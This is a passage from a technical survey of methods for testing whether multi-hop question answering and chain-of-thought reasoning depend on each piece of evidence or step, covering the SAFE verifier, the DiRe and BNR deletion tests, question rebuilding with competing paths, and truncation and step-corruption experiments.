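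In one example from the SAFE paper, the question is whether Missisa Lake and Lake Eden are in the same country. The solver placed Lake Eden in New York, mistaking it for a community there called Eden, and accepted the error when it checked its own step. SAFE's verifier cited the passage that puts the lake in Alberta, Canada. In another example, the question is which of two films had the director who died earlier. The solver began with one man's date of death before establishing that he had directed either film. Its own check missed this, and it eventually answered with the director's name instead of the film's title. SAFE's verifier sent it back to establish the link first.

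The verifier is Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, trained on about 11,500 reasoning steps, some sound and some deliberately corrupted. The steps came from questions that had passed a check for complete evidence. Kwon and colleagues tested the verifier with five solvers of 4 to 14 billion parameters, on 1,000 questions from each of the three multi-hop datasets. They compared it with solvers that did no checking and with solvers that checked their own steps.

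| Method | Average accuracy, judged by a language model | Exactly matching answers |
|---|---|---|
| No verification | 76.7% | 48.9% |
| Self-verification | 75.2% | 52.4% |
| SAFE | 85.6% | 61.5% |

SAFE raised accuracy by 8.8 points on average, and by 11.7 points on MuSiQue, the hardest of the three datasets. Self-verification lowered average accuracy, although it produced more exact matches. One solver, Llama 3.1 8B, improved from 66.6% to 74.3% accuracy when it checked itself, but the other four did worse. When a different model judged the answers, self-verification lowered accuracy for all five. This is fairly strong evidence that self-checking lowers accuracy, but it comes from small models.

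It is less clear how much of SAFE's gain comes from checking, because the verifier's guidance tells the solver what to do next, even after a correct step. Llama 3.1 8B reached 77.9% when the verifier only explained errors and 85.4% when it only gave guidance, the same as with both. All five solvers scored between 84% and 86% with the verifier, although their scores without it ranged from 67% to 81%. Kwon and colleagues take this as a sign that the gains come from external verification and not from any particular solver, but the scores could also converge because the verifier does much of the planning. Comparing SAFE with the trained verifier answering the questions alone would help separate these explanations, but the experiments do not include that comparison.

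The gains were smaller with stronger solvers. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite improved from 85.0% to 88.0%, and GPT-5.4 mini from 86.7% to 90.0%. Each was tested on 300 questions, so the improvements amount to nine or ten more correct answers. On MuSiQue, GPT-5.4 mini scored 80% with SAFE and 82% without it. Stronger models make fewer mistakes for a verifier to catch. The two tests that showed gains are too small to establish whether those gains are reliable.

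In the main tests, the ten supplied passages also always contained all the necessary evidence. In a smaller experiment, Kwon and colleagues removed one gold passage and trained the verifier to write a search query when evidence was missing. Across three solvers, average accuracy was 44.9% with the incomplete passages and 85.8% after the search. A failed grounding check can therefore be useful even when the solver has made no mistake, because it can identify missing evidence.

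### Grounded but idle

A step can pass a grounding check even if the answer does not depend on it, as with the film's release year. SAFE catches obvious cases because its verifier also judges whether each step is useful. But the verifier judges a step by reading it before the chain is complete, and does not test whether removing it changes the answer.

SAFE can miss less obvious cases. If the context again includes e4, which provides a shorter route to the answer, the step "Lind was born in Turku" is still grounded, relevant and new, so SAFE would not reject it, even though the answer can be reached without it.

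## Deleting evidence to see whether a question needs every hop

To find out whether an answer depends on a hop, a tester can delete the hop's evidence and ask the question again. A complete test takes three runs with the same solver. The full run includes all the evidence, the drop run removes the evidence for one hop, and the control run keeps that evidence but removes a similar amount of background text. If the solver is right in the full and control runs but wrong in the drop run, the hop is behaviourally necessary for that solver. Without the control run, a wrong answer in the drop run might only mean that the solver does worse when any text is removed.

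### DiRe: answers from separate parts of the evidence

An early version of the test, DiRe, splits the evidence in two instead of deleting one hop at a time. In *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020) ran a solver twice on each question, leaving out a different part of the gold evidence each time, and kept the answer with the higher confidence. If that answer is right, the solver can reach it without seeing the two parts together. They call this disconnected reasoning, hence DiRe.

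Their example is the question of which country became independent in the year the Cold War began. Only one paragraph in the context mentions a country gaining independence at a particular time, so a solver can answer "India" without knowing when the Cold War began.

Two pieces of evidence allow only one such split, three allow three, and n allow 2<sup>n−1</sup> − 1. DiRe tries every split and counts the question as open to disconnected reasoning if any of them works. In the film example, one split separates e3 from e1 and e2. Given e3 without the others, a solver may confidently answer "Finland", the only country mentioned. Given e1 and e2 without e3, it may answer "Turku" with less confidence. The more confident answer, "Finland", is correct, so DiRe counts this question.

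XLNet, a 2019 language model, scored 71.9 F1 on HotpotQA. Trivedi and colleagues estimated that disconnected reasoning could account for all but 17.5 of those points. A much simpler model scored about 60 F1, and disconnected reasoning failed to account for roughly the same number of points, so most of XLNet's advantage came from better disconnected reasoning. To check the method, Trivedi and colleagues built a version of XLNet that read one paragraph at a time and therefore could not combine evidence. As expected, its DiRe score was almost the same as its ordinary score.

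DiRe shows that a solver could have answered without connecting the evidence, but not how it actually answered. A solver that has memorised the answer will be right on both partial contexts, and DiRe will count this as disconnected reasoning too. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge that the test unfairly penalises models for using prior knowledge. It can also miss reasoning that combines the evidence wrongly. Because it gives one verdict per question, it does not identify the hop that the solver skipped.

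The same paper uses partial contexts to build a harder test. For a two-hop question, the solver receives three contexts, two of which are each missing one gold paragraph. The third has both gold paragraphs but is missing a random background paragraph, so the solver can't identify it by its length. The solver has to say which contexts are sufficient, and it gets no credit for the question if it makes a single mistake. An XLNet model trained specifically to exploit disconnected reasoning reached 59.8 F1 on the original questions but only 40.7 on this version. Crowd workers checked 115 background paragraphs and found only two that could replace a missing gold one, so the "insufficient" labels were mostly correct.

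### The Behavioral Necessity Rate

Tao and colleagues test each hop separately and summarise the results as the Behavioral Necessity Rate, or BNR. Let I⁺ be the set of questions that the solver answers correctly with full evidence, and let H<sub>i</sub> be the hops of question i. D<sub>ih</sub> is 1 if the solver still answers question i correctly after losing the evidence for hop h, and 0 if it does not. Then

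BNR = (1/|I⁺|) Σ<sub>i∈I⁺</sub> (1/|H<sub>i</sub>|) Σ<sub>h∈H<sub>i</sub></sub> (1 − D<sub>ih</sub>)

The inner sum gives the share of a question's hops whose removal loses the answer, and the outer sum averages these shares over the questions. Suppose a solver takes three questions:

| Question | Right with full evidence? | Deletions that lose the answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The film question (three hops) | yes | 2 of 3 | 2/3 |
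| A two-hop question | yes | 0 of 2 | 0 |
| Another two-hop question | no | not counted | none |

The BNR is (2/3 + 0)/2, or 33%. Pooling the five deletions would give 2/5, or 40%, because the longer question would then weigh more.

For a two-hop question, DiRe and BNR use the same two partial contexts but score them differently. If the solver is right and confident without the first hop's evidence, but wrong and unsure without the second's, DiRe counts the question as fully open to disconnected reasoning, while BNR gives it a score of one half.

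### Auditing five benchmarks

Tao and colleagues measured the BNR of three recent models (DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max) on 790 questions from MuSiQue and 300 from each of four other sets. Two of the sets, FalseCoTQA and Plausible Distractors, are adversarial and add false reasoning chains to existing multi-hop questions to make shortcuts harder. The table gives the averages over the three models, in percent.

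| Benchmark | BNR | Full accuracy | Control accuracy | Drop accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 16.6 | 81.2 | 81.5 | 69.7 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 17.0 | 88.6 | 89.1 | 74.5 |
| MuSiQue | 27.4 | 87.4 | 87.3 | 65.4 |
| FalseCoTQA (from MuSiQue) | 43.5 | 63.8 | 59.9 | 36.3 |
| Plausible Distractors (from HotpotQA) | 48.9 | 87.8 | 86.4 | 44.8 |

Correct answers stayed correct after roughly three-quarters or more of the deletions on the three standard benchmarks, and after more than half even on the adversarial sets.

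The ranking of the benchmarks is less certain than the low overall level. The test removed a whole gold paragraph on MuSiQue but only the supporting sentences on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, where the rest of the paragraph may still have contained useful clues. The samples also differ, so the gap between HotpotQA and Plausible Distractors does not measure exactly how much the false chains contributed.

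The controls show that the failures were mostly due to the missing evidence. In a closer check on MuSiQue, Tao and colleagues compared deleting a gold paragraph with deleting nearly the same amount of background text. Of the questions the models had first answered correctly, they still answered 97–98% correctly after the background deletion, compared with 73–76% after losing a gold paragraph. The deletions were matched for length but not position, so the background text may come from several places, while the gold paragraph is one block.

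Lei and Liu (2026), in *SELD*, matched both more closely. On HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, they compared deleting a supporting sentence with deleting another sentence from the same paragraph that had exactly the same number of tokens (the units of text a model reads). In 63–78% of such pairs in their development data, neither deletion changed the solver's answer, right or wrong. They also tested solvers on MuSiQue's own "unanswerable" contexts, which lack necessary evidence. Solvers still correctly answered 18–22% of the questions they had answered correctly with full evidence. That is far fewer than in the audit by Tao and colleagues, probably because the solvers were much smaller (1.5 to 14 billion parameters) and the deletions differed.

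### Why an answer survives

All three bypasses described earlier are possible in the film question. The solver may remember where Turku is, use e4, or name the only country in the context. Each bypass needs a different repair, but we can't tell from a single drop run which occurred.

Recall is the easiest to test on its own, by giving the solver the question without any documents. In *Hi-Q* (2026), GPT-4o-mini gave exactly the right answer this way to 13.1% of MuSiQue questions, 23.1% of 2WikiMultihopQA questions and 29.4% of HotpotQA questions. GPT-5 reached 25.0% on MuSiQue. *LastingBench* (2025) found scores of up to 35% on 2WikiMultihopQA and 41% on HotpotQA, and lower scores on MuSiQue. Some of these answers may be guesses from the wording, especially where the question allows only "yes" or "no".

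However, a solver that fails without documents may still rely on memory when it has some of them. It may not recall who directed the film, for example, but once e1 and e2 have led it to Turku, it can supply the country from memory. *Hi-Q* reports a similar pattern in which GPT-5, when writing search queries for later hops, often filled in linking entities that no retrieved passage had mentioned. A test without documents therefore underestimates how much recall contributes to answers that survive deletion.

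### Rebuilding the questions

REALHOP, by Tao and colleagues, describes a method of the same name for rebuilding questions. The method starts from an existing question and its chain of evidence, and uses language models to write the new facts and sentences. The question in the paper's running example is about a manuscript by a man's son and the museum that displays it.

1. Replace the entities in the question, the evidence and the answer with invented ones. The man becomes Evan Hale, the manuscript *Winter Letters*, and the museum Harbor Museum. The original passages stay in the context as background, with their old names.
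2. Split at least half of the hops, including the last, into premises that work only together. Instead of stating where the manuscript is on display, the text gives its entry number in a catalogue, and then says which museum the catalogue lists for that entry.
3. For each hop, add complete paths to wrong answers. Evan's nephew, for example, wrote *Cedar Pages*, which is on display at West Museum. A solver that looks only for a manuscript in a museum now finds two, and has to use the family relationship to choose between them.
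4. Insert the new sentences into existing passages and record exactly where each fact is.
5. Check that the text expresses the planned facts and that no competing path is also a correct answer. Remove faulty paths, and discard the question if too few remain.

The final questions contain two kinds of competing paths. A strict path has the wrong relation only at the hop under test, and everything after that hop fits the question. A flexible path may have its mismatch at a later hop instead.

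Tao and colleagues finished the dataset before running any deletion tests on it, so they did not choose questions based on the results. Human annotators checked 100 of the rebuilt MuSiQue questions and, after settling their disagreements, accepted 98. In the other two, a pronoun referred to the wrong person and broke the chain.

On the 790 rebuilt questions, the average BNR rose from 27.4% to 94.4%. The questions also became harder, with accuracy on full evidence falling from 86–89% to 69–84%, depending on the model. Of the wrong answers given with full evidence, 64–70% exactly matched the end of a competing path, so the false paths misled the models as intended.

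The models answered fewer of the rebuilt questions correctly, so the two BNR figures cover different questions. Tao and colleagues repeated the comparison on only the questions that each model had answered correctly in both versions, which numbered 482 to 599 depending on the model. The gain was 67–70 points, slightly larger than before. The control results on the rebuilt questions also rule out general sensitivity to deleted text as the main explanation, since the models kept 90–93% of their correct answers when background text was deleted but only about 6% when a gold passage was deleted.

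### Separating the causes

To find out which changes mattered, Tao and colleagues built partial versions of 80 questions, then excluded seven because of faults in the source. One of the seven asked for the child of Mahmoud Mirza's father. Mahmoud Mirza is himself a valid answer, but the answer key listed only Ahmad Shah Qajar. The "gold-only" version has the renamed entities and rewritten evidence but no competing paths. The next two versions each add one kind of competing path, and the last has both. The table gives averages in percent. The six earlier models include GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1.

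| Version | BNR, three recent models | Accuracy, three recent models | Accuracy, six earlier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23.3 | 94.9 | 65.5 |
| Gold-only | 57.9 | 93.0 | 58.8 |
| Gold-only with flexible paths | 85.2 | 89.8 | 34.2 |
| Gold-only with strict paths | 86.8 | 87.9 | 25.3 |
| Both kinds of path | 91.3 | 82.8 | 19.5 |

Renaming and rewriting more than doubled the recent models' BNR while barely changing their accuracy, so a benchmark can depend much more on its evidence without being much harder. A benchmark can also become harder without depending more on its evidence, so a fall in accuracy on an adversarial dataset does not show that the remaining correct answers use every hop.

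Invented entities should make recall almost useless. They also block most alternative routes in the original documents, because a passage about the old museum no longer leads to the new one. The 35-point rise from the original to the gold-only version therefore combines the effects of recall and unannotated evidence, and perhaps some effect of splitting the facts. Cues are the most likely remaining cause. Adding both kinds of competing path raises the BNR by another 33 points.

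Part of the gold-only figure is almost guaranteed, however, because an invented answer appears only in the evidence for the final hop, and a solver without that evidence has almost no way to produce it. The sample has 39 two-hop, 23 three-hop and 11 four-hop questions, so the final hop contributes an average of 41% of a question's score. If deleting it always loses the answer, the other 17 points of the gold-only BNR come from earlier hops, which could contribute up to 59. By this rough calculation, deleting an earlier hop loses the answer only about 29% of the time in the gold-only version, so renaming alone leaves most earlier hops unnecessary. With both kinds of competing path, the figure rises to about 85%.

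To tell whether a model recalled an answer or found it in unannotated evidence, a tester needs further conditions. One gives the model the question without any documents. Another keeps the real names but removes every known statement of a fact, as Yuan and colleagues did with long PDF files. The table shows which causes can still explain a correct answer in each design.

| What the solver receives | Recall | Unannotated second route | Cue |
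|---|---|---|---|
| Original documents without one hop's evidence | yes | yes | yes |
| The question alone | yes | no | only from the question's wording |
| Original documents without any known statement of the hop's fact | yes | only through other facts or missed copies | yes |
| Gold-only version without one hop's evidence | hardly | hardly | yes |
| Version with competing paths, without one hop's evidence | hardly | hardly | much less |

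If the solver succeeds in the second row but fails in the fourth, this suggests it recalled the answer. If it fails with the question alone, succeeds with one passage removed, and fails once every copy of the fact is removed, it was probably using another copy. If it succeeds in the gold-only version but fails once competing paths are added, it was probably guessing from a cue.

### Questions without annotated hops, and long documents

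FRAMES is a set of questions with links to Wikipedia articles but no annotated hops. Tao and colleagues had a model infer a chain for each question and quote its evidence, which gave them 81 usable questions. The three solvers answered 98–99% of the original questions correctly, but the BNR was only 7–8%. On the rebuilt questions, the BNR was 89–90% and accuracy with full evidence was 68–86%. The low original BNR is hard to interpret because complete Wikipedia articles are likely to repeat facts, the solvers may already know many of those facts, and the inferred chains may include hops that the questions never needed.

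The method also produced 216 questions set in documents of roughly 11,000 to 575,000 tokens. These were based on LongBench v2, a long-document benchmark, but used entirely fictional facts. The BNR was 96.5–98.1%. The new questions separated models more clearly than the source questions did. In a multiple-choice format, the scores of 16 models ranged over 59 points, compared with 14 on the source questions. With open-ended answers, Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at 82.6%, and the weakest model scored 26.1%.

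For long documents without annotated hops, a tester can delete text at random. Tao and colleagues tested each question three times, each time removing a continuous fifth of the context from a different place. If an answer depended on a single passage, each deletion would have a 20% chance of removing it, and the answer would stay correct through all three with a probability of 0.8³, or about 51%. The probability would be lower for a question that needed several separate passages. On LongBench v2, 75–82% of the correct answers stayed correct through all three deletions, so many of these questions probably have no single passage that the solver needs. Some answers may have stayed correct through lucky guesses, because the questions are multiple-choice. Random deletion is easy to run, but it does not identify which hop is unnecessary.

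### Limits of the rate

BNR covers only the questions that the solver gets right, which matters most on hard sets. On the long-document questions, Qwen 3.7 Max was right 26.9% of the time, so its BNR of 96.5% describes about 58 of the 216 questions. It does not measure whether the model would have needed every hop for the others. Reports of BNR should therefore always include the solver's accuracy on full evidence.

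Counting only the questions a solver answers correctly with all the evidence also makes some hops look necessary by chance. If a solver picks at random between the true answer and a competing one, then on the questions it happens to get right, it will fail about half of the drop runs even if the missing evidence made no difference. Most published BNR figures use one full run and one drop run per hop, which is too few to identify such cases individually. The controls, which delete only irrelevant background, give a rough idea of the size of the problem. After these deletions, 2–3% of correct answers failed on the original MuSiQue questions and 7–10% on the rebuilt ones. Luck and fragility therefore cannot explain a BNR of 94.4%, but they could make a few unnecessary hops look necessary. For FRAMES, Tao and colleagues ran three trials, and each model's BNR varied by at most 3.3 points between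 them, so the averages are fairly stable, although verdicts on single hops may not be.

Whether a question needs a hop can depend on the solver. In the ablation, the BNR of the original questions was 18% for Gemini 3.6 Flash and 29% for Qwen 3.7 Max. Models that know more facts can also fill in more of the missing evidence, so a BNR measured on questions about real people and places can become outdated, though this is less likely with invented entities. The result also depends on the instructions, because a solver that follows an instruction to use only the given passages may decline to answer in a drop run even though it knows the answer.

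Single deletions also undercount dependence when two routes to the answer overlap, the overdetermination problem described earlier. With e4 in the context, removing e2 or e3 leaves the film question answerable, so only e1 counts and the question scores 1/3. *CUE-R* (Jain and Vedam, 2026) tested for such effects by removing two supporting passages separately and then together. Removing both did far more damage than removing either one, so the single removals had missed some of the solver's dependence on the evidence. A solver can therefore have a low BNR because it has several ways to use the documents, even if it doesn't ignore them.

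Finally, BNR measures how the solver's answers change, not how it reaches them. A solver that always names the only country in the context will fail when e3 is deleted, so the test will count that hop as necessary for it, even though the solver never connected Turku to Lind. Also testing the deletion of e1 and e2, with e3 left in place, would reveal this because the solver would still answer "Finland". A tester who runs only some of the deletions could easily mistake such a solver for one that reasons.

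Evidence can also affect a solver without changing its answer. Lei and Liu looked at the scores that a solver gives to every possible first token of its answer. They compared the scores with and without a sentence by computing

SELD = 1 − ρ(z<sub>full</sub>, z<sub>deleted</sub>)

where each z is the list of scores and ρ is their correlation. A high value means that the solver's preferences among all the possible tokens have shifted. They tested this on pairs of deletions that had both left the answer unchanged. The loss of the supporting sentence produced the higher value in 82.7% of the pairs, where chance would give 50%. The fall in the probability of the original answer picked out the supporting sentence in only 53.9%. The solvers had evidently responded to the supporting sentences, although they could answer the same way without them. This is no proof that they used the sentence to make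 the intended hop, but it does mean that a surviving answer is weak evidence that a solver ignored a passage.

### Blanking out part of a question

When a model answers from memory, there are no documents to delete, but a tester can delete part of the question instead. Researchers use this method to study two-hop recall in which a model combines two remembered facts without writing out the step between them.

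In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) tested models on prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The intended route goes from the song to John Lennon, then to Yoko Ono. To catch shortcuts, they gave each model two incomplete versions of the prompt. "The spouse of the performer is" leaves out the song, so a model that still answers "Yoko Ono" is probably naming a famous spouse. "The spouse of Imagine is" leaves out the first relation, so a correct answer suggests a direct association between the song and Ono. They discarded a question for any model that answered either incomplete prompt correctly.

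Across six models, these tests removed 10–14% of 82,020 questions. The share was probably higher among questions the models could answer, since a model that cannot answer a question from the complete prompt is unlikely to answer it from an incomplete one.

In *Bridge Routing Heads*, Kim, Choe and colleagues (2026) use the same two tests in five languages. They kept a question only if the model could recall both separate facts in the language under test and failed the incomplete prompts in all five languages. For Llama 3.1 70B in English, 10,059 questions remained, and the model answered 35% of them correctly. The recall requirement probably excluded most of the others, since the shortcut tests alone removed few questions in the earlier study.

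A model can pass both tests without joining two facts. Its training text may include a sentence saying that Yoko Ono married the performer of "Imagine", which gives the whole connection at once. Neither incomplete prompt contains enough of that sentence to reveal this. To rule it out, a tester needs facts that no training text has combined.

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) trained Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts, so the models could not have memorised the answers. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a real one. However, a model may not be able to use a fact learned in brief fine-tuning as flexibly as one it has seen many times.

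*Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) tests models on questions that combine real facts in ways hardly anyone would write down, such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. Each type of question has many possible answers, so always giving the most common one would score below 5%. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of the two-hop questions and 34% of the three-hop questions correctly, compared with 9.7% and 3.9% for GPT-4. Gemini's prompts also included the numbers from 1 to 300, which gave it more room to compute before answering. Without them, it scored 46% and 18%. Greenblatt could not switch off Gemini's reasoning and instead counted any response that returned reasoning as wrong, so there is a small chance that hidden reasoning raised the scores.

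The ability to join two or three remembered facts makes it harder to rule out recall in tests that supply documents. A solver with this ability does not need to have seen the whole question before to answer it from memory, and it may fill a gap of more than one hop without writing anything a verifier could check.

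## Testing which steps of a model's written reasoning affect its answer

The deletion tests above change the evidence a solver receives. A tester can also keep the question and evidence fixed and change the solver's chain of thought, the text it writes before it answers. There are four common ways to do this, shown here on the six written steps of the film example.

| Test | In the film example | What the solver does next |
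|---|---|---|
| Cutting the chain short | keep the first two steps and drop the other four | answers at once |
| Deleting one step | drop only "Lind was born in Turku." | answers at once, with the other five steps in view |
| Replacing a step | write "Stockholm" instead of "Turku" | answers at once or keeps writing |
| Resampling | drop "Lind was born in Turku." and everything after it | writes a new ending, then answers |

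A solver that keeps writing after a step is changed may correct the resulting error. Most of the experiments use mathematics problems, whose answers are easy to check, so many of the steps are plans or calculations rather than hops between documents.

### Cutting the chain short

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran an early form of this test on a model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The chains averaged four sentences. They cut each chain off before the first sentence and after every sentence, and had the model answer immediately each time. If the answer is the same at every cut, the written steps probably did not produce it.

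On AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, the full chain changed the answer more than 60% of the time. On three sets of school science questions, it did so less than 10% of the time. On the easiest science set, this may be because the model scored 96% with or without a chain. On AQuA, the chain raised its score from 28% to 43%. A chain can also change answers without improving accuracy much. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, the answers depended on the chain more than on any other set except AQuA, but accuracy rose by only one point.

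Newer reasoning models write much longer chains. Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, measured how much of the end of such a chain a model can do without. They took correct chains of N steps and cut them after step 1, step 2 and so on. At each cut they inserted the marker that ends the model's reasoning, followed by the beginning of an answer for the model to complete. The critical prefix is the shortest opening part of the chain from which the model answers correctly. If c is its length in steps, and ρ is the redundancy of the chain, then

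c = min{k ≥ 1 : solver(r<sub>1</sub>, …, r<sub>k</sub>) = a}

ρ = 1 − c/N

For example, if the model needs the first 4 of 40 steps, the redundancy is 90%.

Zhai and colleagues collected 1,880 correct chains from four models, on 60 grade-school problems (GSM8K) and 150 competition problems (MATH-500). They then repeated the cuts with GPT-4o-mini answering instead of the model that wrote the chain. The last column of the table comes from a separate deletion test, discussed below.

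| Model | Problems | Average steps | Redundancy, model's own answers | Redundancy, outside reader | Steps whose deletion loses the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | GSM8K | 12.0 | 77.8% | 58.1% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | MATH-500 | 21.3 | 69.0% | 58.2% | 8.3% |
| QwQ-32B | GSM8K | 23.0 | 92.5% | 59.7% | 3.0% |
| QwQ-32B | MATH-500 | 46.1 | 91.0% | 60.2% | 0.1% |
| R1-Distill-7B | GSM8K | 5.5 | 67.5% | 34.1% | 4.4% |
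| R1-Distill-7B | MATH-500 | 32.4 | 61.3% | 52.0% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | GSM8K | 16.4 | 90.6% | 33.5% | 8.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | MATH-500 | 61.6 | 90.9% | 31.0% | 0.2% |

Redundancy ranged from 61% to 93% across the eight conditions, and the median critical prefix was a single step in six of them. With the outside reader, redundancy was lower, between 31% and 60%. All four models date from 2025, so the figures may not hold for current models.

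In some chains, the later steps add nothing. One problem gives the domain of log x² as x < a or x > b and asks for a + b. The first of the model's 86 steps establishes that x can be anything but zero, so a and b are both 0. The other 85 steps repeat the same reasoning.

But an answer recovered from the first step may only show that the model could have solved the problem unaided. Unlike Lanham and colleagues, who started from an empty chain, Zhai and colleagues started their count at one step, so their results do not show how many problems the models could answer with no chain. In another of their examples, a problem about seating people in a circle, the first of 141 steps only sets up the calculation and does not contain the answer. The model that answered from that step must have done the remaining calculation without writing it down. The other 140 steps may still contain the full working,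 even if this model can answer without it.

Redundancy fell from 73% on the easiest level of MATH-500 to 46% on the hardest for R1-Distill-7B, and from 94% to 83% for Qwen3. This drop would be expected if the models solved many of the easier problems without their written reasoning. It is only weak evidence for that, because harder problems would need more of their steps anyway.

Zhai and colleagues suggest that the gap between the two readers arises because Qwen3 is unusually good at extracting answers from text in its own style. Qwen3 may also be better than GPT-4o-mini at finishing a maths problem without writing anything. Giving both readers an empty chain would help to separate these explanations. Without that test, even the outside reader's figures include problems that GPT-4o-mini could have solved from the question alone, because it received the question with each prefix.

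Another weakness of the definition is that it takes the first cut that yields the right answer, even if the model answers wrongly at a later cut. If a model had a 5% chance of a lucky guess at each of 30 cuts, and the guesses were independent, it would be right at least once 79% of the time. Real guesses on the same problem are not independent, so the effect is probably smaller, but lucky guesses can only make the critical prefix look shorter.

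Finding the critical prefix also requires knowing the correct answer, so nobody can use it to decide when a model should stop. Zhai and colleagues tried a rule that doesn't need the answer, stopping DeepSeek-R1 when two consecutive steps ended with the same number. This cut the text by 68%, but accuracy fell from 72.5% to 32.5% because the model often restates an intermediate result before the final calculation.

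Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, included the missing control by keeping only problems that a model got wrong in at least four of five attempts without a chain. They removed the steps that state the answer, then found the shortest prefix that was still enough for the model to answer correctly. They then went through this prefix one step at a time, much like the one-pass procedure described earlier, and deleted a step only if the model still usually answered correctly without it and was still fairly likely to write the remaining text.

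Deleting steps in an order based on the model's internal activity left a core that averaged 18–31% of the prefix across five models and two sets of maths problems. A model that needs a chain can therefore still do without much of its text. Deleting steps in random order worked almost as well, leaving 22–33%. The cores were larger, at 31–43%, when Gemini 2.5 Pro read the chains and ranked the steps by importance, which suggests that reading a chain is a poor way to find out which steps the model needs.

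Cutting a chain can also make its content look more important than it is, because the model must then answer from text in an unfamiliar format, which may change the answer by itself. *Why2Speak* (2026) tested models that decide whether to intervene or stay silent. With no reasoning, the base model intervened almost every time, which looks like strong dependence on the reasoning. Compared with neutral filler, however, the content of the reasoning had a measurable but modest effect. The filler serves the same purpose as deleting background text in the evidence tests.

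Whether late steps are padding also depends on the task. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) cut reasoning chains from eight models on seven benchmarks at steps that seemed to come after the answer was settled, and compared these with cuts at nearby and random steps. On some tasks the model had settled on its answer early and the remaining steps were padding, but on others it was still computing the answer at the chosen step, so the cut removed part of that computation.

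### Do rewards that ignore length make padding optimal?

Zhai and colleagues also try to explain why the chains are so long. Developers usually train reasoning models with a reward for correct answers that doesn't depend on length. The paper presents a theorem that under such a reward, no policy with a finite expected length is optimal, so overthinking would be the best behaviour.

In the paper's mathematical model, a problem requires K successful moves. At each turn the policy can try to advance, idle, or stop. An attempt to advance succeeds with probability p. The reward is 1 if the policy has at least K successes when it stops, and 0 otherwise.

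The theorem is false as stated. A policy that keeps trying to advance and stops after the K-th success is a counterexample. Each success takes 1/p attempts on average, so the policy's expected length is finite, at K/p attempts, or six when K = 3 and p = 0.5. It collects its K successes with probability one, so no other policy can earn more.

The proof in the appendix mistakenly treats the number of attempts, M, as independent of their outcomes. On that assumption, all M attempts fail with probability (1 − p)<sup>M</sup>, so any policy that stops has some chance of failure. But a policy that stops only at its K-th success never stops after failures alone. The proof itself constructs such a policy by taking one with expected length t and, whenever it would have stopped with fewer than K successes, continuing until it has K. This adds at most K/p attempts in expectation, so the new policy has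 an expected length of at most t + K/p and is a counterexample to the theorem.

The argument does hold for a policy that can't tell whether its attempts have succeeded. Such a policy always gains by trying again, which might help to explain why models check their work so often. For a policy that can tell, further steps don't change the reward once it has K successes, so this kind of training permits padding but doesn't favour it. The paper's advice to add a small length penalty still makes sense, because the penalty would favour the shorter of two otherwise equal chains.

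### Deleting one step

In an experiment reported in an appendix, Zhai and colleagues deleted single steps and kept the rest of the chain. The models lost the correct answer after 205 of 11,549 deletions. The share ranged from zero for DeepSeek-R1 on GSM8K to 8.9% for Qwen3 on the same problems. Zhai and colleagues conclude that models can do without more than 90% of their individual steps.

This test is very easy to pass because the later steps usually state the answer, so a solver missing a calculation from the middle can copy the result from the end. In the film example, a solver that has lost "Lind was born in Turku" can still read "Turku is in Finland" in the final step and answer "Finland". In another experiment in the same appendix, with QwQ-32B, the last 5% of the chain was enough to recover the answer in all 120 chains. The prompt in the deletion test also told the solver that one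 step was missing.

As with evidence, even if each step can be removed on its own without changing the answer, removing several together may change it, so these figures don't show that a tenth of the chain would be enough. Nikankin and colleagues avoided both problems by first removing the steps that state the answer, then deleting further steps without restoring earlier ones.

*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) scores each step by its causal contribution to the answer, and also finds that only a small subset of steps has much effect. These steps are often interleaved with decorative ones, so a tester who only cuts chains from the end would miss many of the decorative steps. According to the paper, its method is greedy and may overlook some of the ways a step affects the answer.

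### Replacing a step

Lanham and colleagues also replaced a sentence with a mistaken version and had the model write the rest of the chain again. In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The correct answer is 7.2%. When they changed 24% to 20% in the chain, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

On all eight sets of questions, inserted mistakes affected the answers more than cuts did. Part of the reason may be that a false step can mislead a solver that did not need the step. If the context of the film question includes e4, which says that Lind is Finnish-born, a solver that loses the step about Turku can still answer "Finland", but one that reads "Lind was born in Stockholm" in its own reasoning may answer "Sweden". A changed answer after an inserted mistake therefore shows that the solver used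 the content of the step, but not that it needed the step.

An unchanged answer is ambiguous as well, because the model may have noticed the mistake and corrected it. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested nine reasoning models on maths, science and logic problems that all nine had solved. They interfered with each chain at five points, in seven ways, including false calculations, invented facts, random characters and paragraphs from Wikipedia. Each model then continued its own chain eight times.

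The models nearly always recovered, often beginning with an expression of doubt such as "wait" or "let me check". Larger models did better, and early interference did more damage than late. However, irrelevant or misleading insertions could make the chains more than 200% longer, so the models probably weren't simply ignoring them. Anyone who records only the final answer would conclude that many of these insertions had no effect.

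Rewording a chain of reasoning can affect the model's answer even when the meaning stays the same. Lanham and colleagues found that paraphrasing a chain made little difference to accuracy. But von Recum and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy in newer reasoning models, apparently because the paraphrases removed expressions of doubt, which led the models to correct themselves less.

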